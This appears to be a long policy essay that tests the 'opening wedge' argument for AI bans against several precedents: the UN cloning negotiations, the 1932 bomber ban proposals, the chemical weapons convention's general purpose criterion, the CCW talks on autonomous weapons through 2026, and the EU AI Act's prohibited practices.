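A ban that includes a use some governments value may not pass at all. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of somebody else. They left out research (or therapeutic) cloning, in which scientists clone embryos for purposes such as obtaining stem cells. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, the two governments knew a broader ban could not win the consensus it needed. They also hoped a narrow treaty would set a precedent, which is a version of the opening wedge argument.

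All the governments agreed on banning reproductive cloning. But Katie Mantell reported for the news site SciDev.Net that more than 40 of them, led by Costa Rica, the United States and the Vatican, wanted to ban research cloning as well. A second group, led by Belgium and France, wanted each country to decide for itself whether to allow research cloning.

On 6 November 2003, Iran proposed on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference that the UN's legal committee put off the talks for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The voting record in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that Belgium, France, Germany and Britain voted for the delay, while Costa Rica and the United States voted against it. Supporters of a narrow treaty presumably feared that the broader text would win.

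The General Assembly returned to the subject a year early, but the two groups were no closer to agreement. In November 2004, Italy introduced a draft declaration that, according to the United Nations, essentially replaced both treaty texts. The Assembly adopted a final, non-binding version on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members at the time voted for it.

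The declaration calls on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of life. A government could read this as a ban on all cloning, or only on the kinds it already opposed. The United Nations (2005) recorded how delegates explained their votes. Britain said the Assembly had missed an opportunity to ban reproductive cloning, and blamed the "intransigence" of those who would not let other countries permit research. China, India and Britain said their research policies would not change. South Africa, which abstained, thought the drafters had made the text ambiguous on purpose.

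Nigeria's delegate argued that research cloning sacrifices one life to serve another. A government that believed this would have seen research cloning as a wrong to be prevented, and might have seen a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning as permission to continue it. It is therefore too simple to say that the United States and its allies overreached. The failure may also have done little practical harm, because some countries banned reproductive cloning in their own laws and nobody is known to have cloned a person.

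But France and Germany did not get their precedent. Nigeria and Libya called the declaration a step towards a complete ban, and more than 20 years later the UN still has no treaty on either kind of cloning.

### Rivals and converted airliners

In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Adam Thierer argues that bans and pauses on AI development are largely futile because no major power will hold back while its adversaries advance, openly or in secret. He also warns that attempts to reduce one threat to humanity can increase another, including war. But he accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. He objects mainly to bans on developing AI, which leaves room for bans on particular uses.

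Secret development is easiest when a civilian product can do a weapon's job. Governments faced this problem in 1932 at the League of Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva. In June the American ambassador, Hugh Gibson, read out President Herbert Hoover's plan to reduce the world's arms by nearly a third. The plan, recorded in *Declaration by Mr. Gibson (United States of America)* (Gibson, 1932), would have abolished all bombers and prohibited all bombing from the air. The United States would have given up about 300 aircraft.

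But airlines also flew large aircraft. If every country destroyed its bombers, an unscrupulous one with a big civilian fleet could have the others at its mercy, as the history blog Airminded (2006) explains. A conference study in April had already presented international control of civil aviation as necessary for world security. In October, a League of Nations (1932) paper on how to enforce a bombing ban listed regulating civil aircraft among the necessary measures. Cambridge University Press' *technological internationalism* (2021) describes plans that went much further, with countries handing over their bombers and large airliners to the League, which would run its own air force and airline. Countries would have kept only light aircraft.

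In *A Fear for the Future*, a speech to Parliament that November, the British politician Stanley Baldwin (1932) said that the world's air forces ought to be abolished if possible. But he added that this would leave civil aviation, and "in civil aviation you have your potential bombers". He complained that nobody quite knew what "international control" of airlines meant. He thought complete disarmament in the air would require abolishing flying, and he had never known people to give up a new invention.

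In February 1933, Britain proposed abolishing military aviation and controlling civil aviation. Gibson replied that his country's geography made such control "neither feasible nor desirable", according to the newspaper report *Regulation of Aviation*. His government had asked everyone to give up bombers but would not accept the controls on airliners that might have made this safe, and the conference never agreed on a ban.

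Airminded considers the fear of converted airliners somewhat exaggerated, and there were other obstacles to a ban. Britain's official reply to Hoover, the League of Nations' *Statement of Views of His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom* (1932), did not mention the problem of conversion. It offered to prohibit bombing except within agreed limits and to restrict the weight and number of military aircraft. It also pointed out that Britain relied more than any other power on aircraft to police its overseas territories. A government that wanted to keep its bombers for other reasons could use the mixed-use argument to oppose a ban.

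Baldwin did not trust a ban on the act of bombing either, because he thought a country fighting for its life would use any weapon it had. He cited the rapid spread of poison gas in the First World War. He was right about bombing, but in the next war the major powers largely kept gas off the battlefield, even though factories that made civilian chemicals could also make gas. Civilian uses therefore do not by themselves make a ban fail. They make cheating easier, which matters most when the weapon is useful enough for countries to risk breaking the ban.

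Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that governments will regulate AI as they have chemicals. They have agreed binding treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but Dumbacher argues that they have managed informal arrangements at best for information technologies. Their harms are intangible and their uses ambiguous, so leaders feel less urgency about giving up an advantage. However, Dumbacher lists only three such technologies, and one, the radio spectrum, has long had international regulations.

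### Resilience as an alternative

If a dangerous technology is going to spread anyway, governments can prepare for the harm. Kapoor and colleagues favour this approach. They expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these and say it "must become central".

Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is resilient, whether or not the attacker used AI. The hospital's precautions work against both criminals and foreign armies, and they don't require anyone to define autonomy or inspect a foreign laboratory. They also leave people free to use AI for everything else.

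Resilience has a limit, because people can only recover from harm they survive. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, never making the bacteria would be much safer than preparing for their escape. Preparation also costs money every year but helps only if an attack comes, so governments may neglect it as easily as they neglect bans. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that resilience can replace every other defence.

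### What AI researchers think about red lines

AI researchers disagree about red lines even when they share the fear behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could take over AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

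Twenty of the 25 interviewees saw the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. That is looser than an absolute ban, so some who liked the idea might not support a ban.

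A more precise line matches the feared harm less well, a difficulty the interviewers call the specification problem. Suppose a rule forbids any AI system that scores above 90% on a test of research skills. Everybody can tell when a system crosses that line, but a developer might cross it with a harmless system that happens to be good at the test, or stay under it with two systems that are dangerous only in combination. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real fear, but people would keep arguing about what it covered. One participant noted that even a compiler, a standard tool that translates and optimises code, could arguably count as AI improving software.

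Others worried about enforcement. One researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that developers were obeying the rules, and some thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems to themselves, so outsiders might not know when somebody had broken the rules.

Two participants also saw problems with timing. The one who worried that early red lines would hinder beneficial work thought late ones would be useless. The other expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much happening.

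Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they had automated. Five clearly preferred this to fixed limits, often without being asked. But transparency does not itself stop anyone from doing anything, so it helps only if somebody is willing and able to act on the reports.

The interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many researchers hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to sort the participants' positions for their charts. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, and rapid progress since then may have changed some minds.

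### Banning every purpose except the permitted ones

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention use the general purpose criterion to ban weapons without banning the useful materials that go into them. Under the chemical treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

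Phosgene caused most of the deaths from chemical weapons in the First World War, and factories now make large amounts of it as an ingredient for plastics. The drafters didn't have to classify it as a weapon or a raw material, because the rule depends on its purpose and quantity. A company may turn phosgene into plastic, but an army that puts it into shells has made a chemical weapon. A stockpile far larger than any factory could use would also break the rule, even if its owner called it industrial.

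This rule deals well with three of the four objections. Drafters do not need a complete definition or list, because the rule covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet invented. The treaty did not list Novichok nerve agents when attackers in England used one to try to kill a former Russian spy in 2018, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. The members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. Changing how a chemical is delivered does not evade the rule either, so Germany's 1915 excuse that the ban covered only projectiles would fail. The rule also still allows people to use toxic chemicals to make plastics.

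The criterion does less to stop rivals from cheating, because nobody can see a purpose, so the chemical treaty also relies on inspection. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, set out what governments must declare and where inspectors should look. A country must declare every site that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may visit any site that makes more than 200 tonnes. The limits are much stricter for nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful uses. Inspectors can ask a factory manager to account for 50 missing tonnes without knowing what the manager intends.

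The biological treaty has a similar criterion but no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk.

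Even inspection does not stop a determined government. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Its air force then dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. Chlorine also purifies water and is on none of the schedules, so inspectors had no routine way to track it. The criterion made the attacks illegal, and OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. But Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria from punishment.

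The list of permitted purposes can also create loopholes. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, a term the treaty does not define. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021 that using such gases this way was not legitimate law enforcement.

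### Would the same criterion work for AI?

A government could copy the criterion by banning AI for certain purposes, such as designing nerve agents, while leaving people free to build and use general models. But this ban would be harder to enforce than one on chemical weapons. A factory uses up phosgene when it makes plastic, so if more is gone than the plastic required, some may have been diverted. An AI model isn't used up, so the same model can help with homework and then a cyberattack without leaving a shortfall for inspectors to find. The computing power a company buys is easier to measure, but knowing the amount is little help in predicting how the company will use it.

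The criterion also works only when the danger comes from people who mean harm, as it does with nerve gas and abuse images. It would not stop well-meaning developers from losing control of a system built for medical research, which any sensible list of permitted purposes would include. A rule against that danger has to limit what AI systems can do or how developers build them, which brings back the specification problem.

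The chemical treaty suggests a way to reduce that problem. It defines what is illegal in general terms and uses exact numbers to decide where inspectors should go. A score on a research test might likewise be a good reason to send an inspector, even though it would be a poor definition of dangerous AI. If the chosen score turned out to be wrong, officials could change it without renegotiating the ban. This would also give governments the reports that most of the interviewed researchers wanted, and some power to act on them.

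The four objections are therefore strong against banning a whole technology that people value, but much weaker against banning it only for particular purposes. They also have little force against banning something with no important uses, such as mirror bacteria. The exception is the objection about rivals, which applies to narrow bans too. A ban on something that governments badly want still needs inspections and a penalty for cheating, because careful wording alone does not make them comply.

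Campaigners should therefore hope that a first AI ban gives later drafters a way to separate weapons from useful technology. The chemical treaty's drafters could build on the biological treaty's criterion for separating weapons from useful materials. An AI ban with a similar criterion, and with inspectors, would be worth copying even in a licence or a safety standard. If the first ban only names a technology, later drafters who copy it will have to argue again about how to tell military uses from civilian ones, as with bombers and airliners.

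## What has the campaign against autonomous weapons shown so far?

In 2020, Jones and Aguirre chose autonomous weapons as a test of the opening wedge argument. By December 2026, the campaign was more than 13 years old, and governments had not yet agreed even to start negotiating a treaty.

### Thirteen years of meetings

Activists launched the campaign in London in April 2013, and diplomats responded quickly. CCW members agreed that year to discuss the weapons, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Members then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which also decides by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine.

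Supporters of a treaty wanted more than principles. In 2023 Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and eleven other delegations submitted a draft, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That October UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The next month CCW members gave the experts the more modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In diplomatic language, an instrument can be a binding treaty or a voluntary text.

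The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC repeated their call for binding rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

The campaign has had far more success in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In 2023, 164 states voted in its disarmament committee for the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked for a report on governments' views. Another resolution received 156 votes in November 2025, and on 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for one that called on CCW members to move to negotiations. About the same number of states now support a stronger demand, but the campaign has not won over the main opponents. The United States,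 which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against the 2026 one.

### From a blanket ban to two tiers

At first the campaign wanted a complete ban on developing, making and using fully autonomous weapons. By 2019 it was asking for a treaty that would ban some weapons and require that others stay under human control. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a similar approach, which diplomats call the two-tier proposal.

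The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that target people, such as a drone that searches a town for anyone carrying a rifle, and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. The second tier would regulate the rest, such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. It would, for example, limit what these weapons may attack, where and for how long, and require that a person be able to step in and switch them off.

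A two-tier approach avoids the long list of exemptions that a blanket ban would need. The campaign still uses both versions of its demand. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, Stop Killer Robots describes its policy as "new international law to ensure human control over force" and invites visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots".

States that accept two tiers can still disagree about whether the first tier bans anything new. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles whose prohibitions covered only weapons already illegal under humanitarian law. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that a careful army might now use lawfully.

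The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. It excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair understood this to exclude a drone that soldiers send to hit a particular column of trucks at a time they choose, but not one they tell to find and destroy any military trucks in a valley, because that drone selects which trucks to attack.

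Most of the agreed measures belong to the second tier. They include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and the length and area of an operation, and, where feasible, a way to stop the weapon. Under the report, states should also guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The first tier is almost empty. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. They had not agreed to ban weapons that target people, and a ban on unpredictable weapons had dropped out of the text despite wide support.

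A campaign that began by demanding a ban has therefore produced something closer to a draft safety standard. That may suit critics such as kbog, who wanted armies to learn how to make autonomous systems reliable, but it is less useful to anyone who wanted a first ban that later campaigners could copy.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several proposals for what the experts should do next. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares them with the final decision:

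| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair (Peru) | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Final decision | A text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

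Most of the governments taking part wanted a binding protocol. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. If each had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%.

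*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by an employee of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

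The final document gives the experts two more years, with ten days of meetings in 2027 and ten in 2028. They must then recommend whether their text should become a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so the governments that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028.

Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much the agreement to hold more talks achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

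The experts' successive tasks partly support Nakamitsu. In December 2021, members asked them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN 2022). In 2023 the task was to write elements of an instrument, and in 2026 it was to write the instrument itself. The 2026 task uses the same verb as the 2021 one, but the product is more definite. At roughly one step every two or three years, a treaty could easily take until the 2030s.

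### The reasons states gave for resisting

The United States argued for a voluntary text in a paper dated 4 November. It said states could revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds, because the American plan allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version, two years after the seven states wanted a draft treaty. But ratification takes time. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force almost three years after states adopted it in 1995, so a treaty agreed in 2028 might not bind anyone until about 2031.

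Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the October resolution in New York, and China abstained.

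Turkey's delegate told the experts in September that their work should neither "serve as a step towards" a binding instrument nor form the basis for one. Turkey would join the consensus on the report only on the understanding that the word "must" referred to obligations states already had. A legislator who fears that one measure will lead to another might likewise accept the first only with a safeguard against the second. If other governments respect Turkey's condition, the agreed elements will be much less useful to campaigners, who want to turn them into a treaty.

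In 2024 Japan's government told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones, and that the countries with advanced technology needed to take part. A treaty without China, North Korea and Russia would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours. That is a strong objection for a country in Japan's position, but waiting for all three to agree lets any one of them delay a treaty.

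### Did the ban on blinding lasers help?

In 2015, Crootof called the ban on blinding lasers a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons because autonomous weapons met so few of the conditions for a successful ban. In another article that year, *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof argued that armies already used autonomous weapons. If so, a ban would no longer be early.

Campaigners can reply that a ban is more urgent for a weapon armies find useful, because it will spread faster. That is a good reason to want a ban, but Crootof's question was whether states would agree to one. So far Crootof's forecast has held up better. The American case for autonomous weapons in 2026 rested on the kind of military advantage that blinding lasers never offered.

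The laser protocol was more useful as a drafting model. Besides its ban, it requires armies to take precautions against blinding people with other lasers. The two-tier proposal has much the same structure. In 2021 CCW members told the experts to take existing protocols into account, so the precedent had some official standing.

But the experts could not use the protocol's main test, the purpose for which a weapon was designed. The chair recorded in September that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. What the system can do matters more, because an army could say that it had designed a drone to protect a base, then send the same drone to hunt people in a village. A test of purpose let governments keep the laser devices they wanted, but for autonomous weapons it would probably let them keep almost everything.

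The laser ban may also have encouraged campaigners to rely on the CCW for too long. Autonomous weapons were always closer in military value to landmines, which the CCW had failed to ban, than to blinding lasers.

### Have other AI rules borrowed the language?

The clearest borrowing from the weapons talks is in the 2023 US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which says that armies should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The CCW's 2019 principles had called for the use of new weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The declaration covers military AI in general, including systems that are not weapons, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Wording from the talks thus spread to a related technology without a ban. But the declaration is not binding, and the government that issued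 it opposes a treaty.

The campaign's central idea also appears in at least one civilian text. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is also voluntary, says that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Campaigners had been saying almost the same thing about weapons for eight years, so they probably influenced the recommendation, though UNESCO's drafters might have reached such a simple principle on their own.

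Other similarities are weaker evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stop them and understand the risk of automation bias. The September report on weapons contains similar measures, but the EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the report may have borrowed from the Act rather than the reverse. The Act also excludes military systems, and lawyers working on automated decisions about loans or welfare had their own reasons to want a person in charge.

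None of these texts limits how companies train AI or how capable it may become, the areas where Jones and Aguirre hoped a precedent would help. The agreed language is mostly about human responsibility, which a government can easily accept without giving up a weapon or a product.

### How the result bears on the opening wedge argument

The campaign has mainly tested the argument's first premise, that the first ban is winnable, and the results so far count against it. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people is close to the narrow first ban that Aguirre suggested, and it was not adopted either.

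The best time for an early ban has probably passed. Founders Pledge described slaughterbots as common in Ukraine, whereas activists quoted by ABC News said that armies had used drones that strike independently only in some instances. They may partly disagree because they define these weapons differently. Many drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last stretch after a pilot has chosen the target, and the experts' description could exclude them because a person made that choice. Either way, armies now have experience with these weapons that they lacked in 2013, and companies have purchase orders to protect.

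The critics cannot yet say that the second premise has also failed, because there is no first ban to show whether one would help with a second. There is also little sign that the campaign has used up goodwill. The number of states willing to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The United States did turn against the resolutions, but a change of president in 2025 explains that better than irritation with campaigners.

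As a dry run for governing AGI, the talks have been discouraging. The United States and China lead in advanced AI, and in October one voted against negotiations and the other abstained. Landmine campaigners had already discovered the weakness of this consensus forum in the 1990s, which undercuts a reply Aguirre could make, that it is better to discover it on weapons than on AGI.

Autonomous weapons and AGI are less alike than Jones implied when he warned that a reckless race to AGI would be hard to avoid if the campaign against the weapons failed. An autonomous weapon mostly endangers the other side, so a government can want its own and fear only its enemy's. AI that escapes its developers' control would also endanger the country that built it, which gives even a leading power a reason to accept limits. Failure on weapons is therefore weaker evidence about AGI than Jones suggested, and success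 would have been weaker evidence too.

Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. They could probably get a stronger text that way, and sooner than 2028. The treaty would start without the United States and Russia, and probably without China. It could still discourage smaller armies from buying the weapons and make exporters more careful. But it would be a limited precedent for restricting advanced AI, because it would lack the governments whose agreement matters most.

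## Have the first legal bans on AI practices led to more?

Civilian AI is a better test of what a first ban leads to, because the campaign against autonomous weapons has yet to win one. In 2019, American cities began to forbid their officials to use face recognition, and a European Union (EU) ban on eight AI practices took effect in February 2025.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids companies to sell AI systems for certain practices, and forbids organisations to use AI in those ways. The original eight bans are narrower than their names suggest:

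| Practice | What limits the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Applies only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character | Applies only if the score leads to unfair treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
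| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build a database | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exempts medical and safety uses |
| Inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Exempts some sorting of lawfully acquired data |
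| Live face recognition by police in public places | Exempts searches for certain victims and suspects, and the prevention of imminent threats |

Police need permission from a court or an independent authority to use live face recognition under one of these exemptions, except in emergencies. Article 5 does not ban police from searching recorded footage for a suspect's face, though other parts of the Act regulate that. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for wider bans on biometric surveillance, but ARTICLE 19 reports that the final negotiations weakened these considerably.

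The Act bans uses because it is modeled on product safety law, whose rules depend on what a product is for. Software that reads facial expressions might help a doctor judge a patient's pain, or help a manager check whether staff look bored. Article 5 forbids only the second use. Companies that develop general-purpose models have other duties under the Act, such as documenting the models and reducing serious risks from the most powerful ones. But Article 5 does not forbid building a model, however capable it is.

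Some people who want stricter limits consider this a poor precedent. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that companies may still build the banned systems internally and may treat fines as a cost of doing business. The post predicts that a ban on AGI would follow the same product safety model, because the Act set the first precedent for "banning" AI. It is right about development, but the fines are not trivial. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3.5 billion.

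The bans also apply only within the EU. The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European digital rights groups and partners such as Amnesty International object that companies in the EU may still develop and export systems they cannot sell there.

### How the list grew from eight bans to ten

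Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. The Commission can only propose a change, which the Parliament and the member governments must then pass as a new law. The yearly review therefore doesn't make a new ban any easier to pass.

Lawmakers instead added the first two new bans through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package the Commission proposed in 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It kept all eight original bans. The new ones were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

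Member governments disagreed about using the package to add bans. In comments to the Council of the European Union, Ireland supported adding a ban on both kinds of material. Finland objected that new prohibitions would make the law less predictable and could delay the rest of the package, which companies needed well before August 2026. EDRi and its partners agreed that the harms were severe, but thought lawmakers had rushed the bans and should have used the yearly review, with proper public consultation.

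The regulation's preamble gives the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for acting. It also mentions the review clause, so the clause helped justify the change even though lawmakers did not follow its procedure.

The new bans treat dedicated and general tools differently. Nobody may sell an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent. For general image generators, the ban works much like a safety standard. A company may sell one unless users can readily and repeatedly get such pictures from it and the company has failed to take reasonable precautions. If a user gets around good safeguards, only the user breaks the law, though the company must take reasonable steps to correct the problem. According to the preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images.

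EDRi worries that companies will protect themselves by blocking too much, including lawful sexual content and health information. The final text reduces that risk by exempting, among other things, medical uses and pictures that do not show a real person realistically. Some risk remains because companies face a large fine for blocking too little but not for blocking too much.

These additions are some evidence for the opening wedge argument, because lawmakers could insert two short paragraphs into a list already backed by penalties and regulators. But they might well have banned these systems without the list. Britain had no such list, and it still passed a ban on programs made to create child abuse images in April 2026, more than two months before the EU acted.

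The EU acted on a harm with identifiable victims instead of extending its ban on emotion recognition. That ban stops employers from using the technology on their staff, but police and border guards may still use it on suspects and migrants. Lawmakers would only have had to add those two settings to the ban, so their choice suggests that bans don't spread mainly to the most similar practices. EDRi sees the choice as "a selective recognition of harms" that depends on political and media attention.

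The same regulation postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk AI. Those for uses such as hiring and policing will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. This resembles the kind of bargain Volokh recommended, in which lawmakers add one restriction and relax another. But EDRi fears that the bans made a deregulatory package look protective, and that lawmakers will now reopen digital laws whenever industry complains. Lawmakers could also use the quick addition of these bans as a precedent for removing bans just as quickly.

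### Have other governments copied the list?

In the August 2026 survey, Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Eighteen of the twenty had something in the survey's category of prohibitions and monitoring, though Chile had only a bill. Nigeria and South Africa had nothing. The EU and Brazil together accounted for about a third of the prohibitions.

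Most of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. They match international proposals poorly. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines report that participants in their workshops agreed on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control over AI, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and lethal autonomous weapons. Only 43% of the prohibitions fall within these areas, although the survey left out military rules. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

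Making a nerve agent is a crime in most countries, with or without AI, so in that respect these gaps are smaller than they look. But the international proposals aim to keep AI from being able to help at all. Only 24 of the 127 prohibitions concern a capability, and about a fifth of those are in binding law, compared with about half of the bans on uses. None of the capability bans sets a level of capability at which it takes effect.

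Governments also address the same danger in incompatible ways. On loss of control, ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates oppose AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for a way to switch systems off immediately. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's voluntary code commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A treaty drafter therefore has no wording to adopt that most countries already share.

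Conversely, eight of the Article 5 provisions, such as those on face scraping and live face recognition, fit none of the six areas. The Global Call gives mass surveillance as an example of a red line, so its organisers don't disagree with the EU about this. Still, the largest set of binding AI bans in the survey mostly concerns dangers that were not central to the international campaign.

The survey records what each government has adopted but does not trace whether one copied another. Chile comes closest to copying. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's text closely follows the EU Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. France and Germany are not examples of copying, because the EU's bans apply to them directly under EU law.

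Other governments that borrowed from the Act for their rules on testing AI mostly took its category of high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet certain conditions. Of the twenty, only the EU and South Korea have passed binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and South Korea mainly restricts practices without banning them. Other governments therefore copied the Act's rules for managing risks more than its bans. That could change, since Article 5 had applied for only eighteen months when the survey ended, and Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were still considering broad AI bills.

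### Face recognition in American cities

Bans on face recognition spread much faster. By the end of 2021 more than a dozen American cities had followed San Francisco. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, also banned its use by private businesses open to the public, such as shops and hotels.

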